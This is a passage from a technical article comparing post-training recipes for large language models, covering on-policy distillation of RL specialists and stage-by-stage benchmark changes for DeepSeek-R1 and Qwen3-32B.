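On the six benchmarks where an RL specialist was best, the student scored between 0.8 points below and 1.8 points above that specialist. A single model matching several specialists is strong evidence that the merge works, but the scores aren't evidence that the student surpassed them. Its largest lead, 1.8 points on HMMT, is about half a problem if the test has 30 problems, as in recent years.

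Two results contradict the claim in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. On BrowseComp, the student closed only 2.9 points of a 9.2-point gap, and in creative writing it lost 3.9 points. Writing was also the weak point of Amazon's chain, even though Amazon combined skills in a different way.

The BrowseComp result may reflect a limit of on-policy training. Web research can take dozens of steps, and the teacher gives feedback only on the steps the student has taken. If the student rarely reaches the pages that matter, it gets little feedback on how to use them. SFT on the teacher's own searches would train the student on complete, successful examples, much as a cold start does.

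### What distillation replaced

On-policy distillation replaced a different stage in each recipe. Xiaomi presents it as an alternative to training on a fixed dataset of the specialists' answers, the role that rejection-sampled SFT plays in R1. The experiments on forgetting partly support the change, since SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers during training than when the dataset was fixed in advance.

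In DeepSeek-V4, distillation replaced the final mixed RL stage. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this the critical change in a pipeline that otherwise largely follows V3.2's. If DeepSeek kept V3.2's other steps, V4 still returned to SFT, training the student on the specialists' answers, but followed it with distillation instead of outcome RL.

MiMo-V2-Flash also still uses some SFT on specialists' text, since earlier specialist checkpoints generated the answers for its first SFT stage. If those checkpoints had been trained with RL, the full sequence is RL, SFT, more RL and then distillation.

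DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4's three levels of effort, a direct-answer mode and two reasoning modes, using different length penalties and context limits. The merge therefore has to combine modes as well as domains. Qwen3 combined its modes in the fusion stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* reports more than ten teachers for V4.

As in R1, both companies still use RL to discover new skills and a separate step, some form of imitation, to combine them. The imitation now uses the student's own answers and a score for every token, so it resembles RL in how it gathers data and SFT in what the student copies.

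The sequence can continue after one merge. Xiaomi suggests sending the merged student back into specialist RL to produce better teachers. According to Interconnects, NVIDIA ran two such rounds of distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten teachers. Other developers kept the older method. For MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, Microsoft trained three specialists with RL, combined them through SFT on their reasoning traces and finished with more RL.

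### Interference, parallel teams and cost

Developers give three main reasons for merging specialists. Xiaomi's reason is interference, where improving one skill makes another worse, which it calls a "see-saw" effect. The best measurements of interference come from the chained recipes. NVIDIA's preference stage lowered its IF-Eval score by 20.7 points, and Amazon found that preference RL on some prompt sets damaged coding, science or instruction following. Mathematics and code interfered much less. NVIDIA's scores in both rose over the chain, and NVIDIA reports that mathematics RL also helped with code.

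This suggests that interference depends on which rewards a developer combines. Interference is a good reason to separate preference training from strict instruction following, but a weaker reason to train separate specialists in mathematics and code. The student's loss in creative writing shows that merging can also cause interference.

Training specialists in parallel saves time and makes problems easier to fix. Suppose seven RL stages take two weeks each. A chain needs 14 weeks, and a problem in the second stage can force the developer to repeat the five that follow. Seven teams working on separate specialists need two weeks plus the time for distillation, and they can replace one weak teacher without retraining the rest. The RL runs use about the same GPU time either way. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who worked on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, consider these advantages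 a major reason for the change, though their view rests on experience rather than measurement. In their conversation for Interconnects, Lambert says that Olmo 3's recipe stayed simple partly because Ai2 couldn't organize a more complex one.

Compute requirements are harder to judge. On-policy distillation took far less compute than RL in Alibaba's test on Qwen3-8B, but that comparison left out the compute used for the teacher, and a merged recipe has to train many teachers. The teachers also have to stay available during distillation to score the student's answers.

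Chained RL also saves time. Wang and colleagues point out that a program can check a mathematics answer far faster than it can run tests on code, so the slowest checks delay a mixed batch. Separate stages avoid that delay and let developers choose the answer length and learning rate for each domain.

Amazon did not try merging specialists, and Xiaomi's table compares its student model only with that model's teachers. A developer could separate the value of the merge from that of the specialists by training one set of specialists and combining them in two ways with equal compute. One way would be SFT on the specialists' answers followed by mixed RL, as in V3.2, and the other would be on-policy distillation. Training one model through chained RL stages with the same prompts and total compute would show whether separate specialists were needed.

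## The recipes side by side

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta published the five recipes below before Amazon, NVIDIA and Xiaomi designed their chains and merges. The entries come from *DeepSeek-R1*, *Kimi k1.5*, *Qwen3 Technical Report* and Meta's accounts of Llama 3 and Llama 4. "General" means non-reasoning data such as conversation, writing and factual questions.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | Qwen3 flagships | Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
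|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage order | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT, general RL | general SFT, warm-up SFT, RL | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT, general RL | SFT then DPO, six times | SFT, online RL, DPO |
| Who wrote the cold-start data | R1-Zero, with rewriting by annotators and DeepSeek-V3 | an unnamed model | QwQ-32B | no cold start | no cold start described |
| Size of the SFT sets | thousands, then 804,745 | about 2 million, then undisclosed | both undisclosed | total undisclosed | undisclosed |
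| General share of SFT examples | 22% of the later set | 54% of the text examples | undisclosed | 53% | undisclosed |
| When general data enters | after reasoning RL | before RL | after reasoning RL | in the first SFT stage | undisclosed |
| Starting point of the later SFT | base model | no later SFT | RL model | apparently the pre-trained model, every round | no later SFT |
| Reward in the last stage | rules, language consistency and, for 400 steps, reward models | correctness and length | rules, comparison with a reference answer, and a reward model | none (DPO on human preferences) | none (DPO, source of pairs undisclosed) |
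| Scores by stage | yes | no | yes, for Qwen3-32B from reasoning RL onwards | no | no |

The general shares follow each developer's own categories, so they are only roughly comparable.

Of the five recipes, only R1 and Qwen3 return to SFT after RL, and only they are known to leave general data out until reasoning RL has finished. Moonshot and Meta (for Llama 3) included general examples in their first SFT stage, where those examples made up more than half of the text. A developer that leaves general data out before RL needs a later stage to add it, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both used SFT for that.

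DeepSeek and Alibaba also each took their cold-start reasoning traces from a model already trained with RL. However, QwQ-32B was a finished product, while R1-Zero was an experiment with poor general skills. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists scores of 83.9% on IF-Eval and 89.5% on ArenaHard for QwQ-32B, compared with 46.6% and 53.6% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek therefore had to rewrite R1-Zero's traces to make them readable, whereas Alibaba could mostly filter QwQ-32B's.

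Four of the five recipes end with some training on preferences, through either a reward model or DPO. Kimi k1.5 is the exception.

The last stages of R1 and Qwen3 cover different general tasks. R1's includes safety, which Alibaba doesn't list for Qwen3, and Qwen3's includes tool use. R1 cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because it considers RL environments for tool use fairly easy to build. On BFCL, which tests tool calls, Alibaba reports 56.9% for R1 and 70.3% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B had already scored 69.0% after reasoning RL, so most of that lead came before general RL.

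### What R1 and Qwen3-32B gained at each stage

DeepSeek and Alibaba both published scores after reasoning RL, after the SFT stage that mixed reasoning with general data, and after general RL. Their stage-by-stage results share six benchmarks. Qwen3-32B's scores are for thinking mode, and the numbers in brackets are changes from the previous stage:

| Benchmark | R1: reasoning RL | R1: mixed SFT | R1: general RL | Qwen3-32B: reasoning RL | Qwen3-32B: mixed SFT | Qwen3-32B: general RL |
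|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 72.0 | 78.1 (+6.1) | 83.3 (+5.2) | 73.0 | 78.4 (+5.4) | 85.0 (+6.6) |
| ArenaHard | 73.2 | 75.6 (+2.4) | 92.3 (+16.7) | 86.8 | 89.4 (+2.6) | 93.8 (+4.4) |
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 (+4.1) | 79.8 (+1.7) | 83.8 | 81.9 (−1.9) | 81.4 (−0.5) |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 (+1.1) | 65.9 (+1.3) | 68.4 | 67.2 (−1.2) | 65.7 (−1.5) |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 71.2 (+0.5) | 71.5 (+0.3) | 68.8 | 69.0 (+0.2) | 68.4 (−0.6) |
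| MMLU-Redux | 93.0 | 93.1 (+0.1) | 92.9 (−0.2) | 91.4 | 91.0 (−0.4) | 90.9 (−0.1) |

DeepSeek and Alibaba tested their models in similar but not identical ways. For AIME, both averaged scores over 64 answers per question at a sampling temperature of 0.6, but DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens and Alibaba at 38,912. For GPQA, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and Alibaba 10. Their LiveCodeBench questions also come from different periods, August 2024 to January 2025 for DeepSeek and October 2024 to February 2025 for Alibaba. The period matters a little, since Alibaba lists R1 at 64.3% on its version and DeepSeek reports 65.9% on its own. Comparing how much each model changed is therefore safer than comparing the models' scores directly.

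Neither model's score on GPQA or MMLU-Redux, which test science and general knowledge, changed by more than a point over the two stages.

The two models' IF-Eval scores rose in almost the same way, with SFT and general RL each contributing about half of the improvement. The test has 541 prompts, so each of the four gains amounts to 28 to 36 more prompts answered correctly.

The match is surprising because the two SFT stages had different starting points, and the rewards may have differed too. During general RL, Alibaba used rules to check whether answers followed instructions. DeepSeek credits R1's IF-Eval score partly to instruction-following data in the last SFT and RL stages, but doesn't say how much of this data it used or how it scored the answers. The similar gains could be a coincidence, since there are only two recipes to compare.

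General RL brought the largest ArenaHard gain in both recipes, but R1 gained almost four times as many points as Qwen3-32B. R1 had more room to improve, and general RL also closed a larger share of its distance to a perfect score, 68% compared with 42% for Qwen3-32B. The two models finished only 1.5 points apart.

Qwen3-32B scored 86.8% before Alibaba added any general post-training data, slightly above the 85.5% that DeepSeek reports for the fully post-trained DeepSeek-V3. One possible reason is that Qwen3-32B picked up some of QwQ-32B's conversational style from the cold start. Pre-training may also have helped, because Alibaba included synthetic question-answering and instruction data, while DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pre-training data. The scoring may also have differed. DeepSeek had GPT-4 Turbo judge only the final summary of each answer, but Alibaba doesn't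 describe its judging method.

### Why AIME rose in one recipe and fell in the other

Over the last two stages, R1 gained 5.8 points on AIME and Qwen3-32B lost 2.4. The difference of 8.2 points is equivalent to about two and a half of the exam's 30 questions. Each of the four scores behind it averages 1,920 answers, so if every question were equally hard, the standard error of the difference would be

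$$\sqrt{\frac{0.740\times0.260+0.798\times0.202+0.838\times0.162+0.814\times0.186}{1920}}\approx0.018$$

or 1.8 points. Sampling error therefore can't explain the gap, although repeating the training with different random seeds might change it. LiveCodeBench shows a similar split, with R1 gaining 2.4 points and Qwen3-32B losing 2.7.

Most of the AIME gap, 6.0 of the 8.2 points, appeared during the SFT stage. General RL accounts for the other 2.2 points, which is little more than the standard error. On LiveCodeBench, general RL accounts for 2.8 of the 5.1 points, so an explanation that fits AIME may not fit code equally well.

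**Restarting or continuing.** The AIME changes during SFT measure different things in the two recipes. Qwen3-32B's fall of 1.9 points is a change within one model, while R1's rise of 4.1 points is the difference between a student and its teacher. Only Qwen3's SFT continued from the weights that reasoning RL had produced, so only it could damage them. The experiments on forgetting suggest that using the model's own answers may not have prevented that damage.

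Reasoning examples supplied about 94% of the tokens in R1's large SFT set, or roughly 4 billion tokens per pass. Alibaba didn't disclose the mix of its fusion data, but if most of it was direct answers, Qwen3-32B would have trained on much less long reasoning than R1 did at this stage.

These two explanations are hard to separate because the starting point affects how much reasoning data a developer needs. A developer that restarts from the base model has to include enough examples to rebuild the reasoning ability, while one that continues from the RL model can use far fewer because the model can already reason. Comparing more published recipes might not help much if developers that restart also tend to use more reasoning data.

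After reasoning RL, R1 scored 74.0% on AIME and Qwen3-32B scored 83.8%, so R1 had more room to improve. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% from the same base model as R1, so DeepSeek knew a higher score was possible. Qwen3-32B may already have been close to the limit for its size.

A ceiling on test scores can't fully explain this, however. Both models had more than 30 points left to gain on LiveCodeBench, yet one score rose while the other fell. The larger Qwen3 flagship started even higher on AIME, at 85.1%, but its score didn't fall.

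The choice of checkpoint could produce a similar pattern. If Alibaba chose the checkpoint for fusion partly for its high AIME score, that score may have been high by chance, and later scores would tend to be lower. Alibaba doesn't explain how it chose the checkpoint.

**Model size.** R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as Qwen3-32B. A larger model might learn general skills without disturbing its reasoning as much. But R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure the models are nearly the same size.

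The AIME score of Alibaba's larger flagship rose by 0.6 points over the same stages, which is some evidence that size matters. But the two flagships' changes differ by 3.0 points, less than twice the standard error of that difference, which is about 1.7. The larger model also has a mixture-of-experts design, as R1 does, so architecture could matter as well as size.

R1 was still rewarded for solving reasoning problems during general RL, the last stage, while Qwen3-32B may no longer have been trained on mathematics and competitive programming. This could explain much of the LiveCodeBench gap, more than half of which comes from general RL. But it can't explain why the AIME scores had already diverged during SFT.

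Readers can't tell from the published scores which of these explanations is right, because R1 and Qwen3-32B differ in all five respects. Several could also be true together. For example, a small model might lose reasoning skill only when the SFT data contains few reasoning examples.

Eight runs on one model could separate three of the explanations. They would cover every combination of two starting points for SFT (the base model or the RL checkpoint), two proportions of reasoning data, and general RL with or without reasoning questions. Repeating the runs from an earlier RL checkpoint would test whether headroom matters, and repeating them on a larger model would test whether model size matters.
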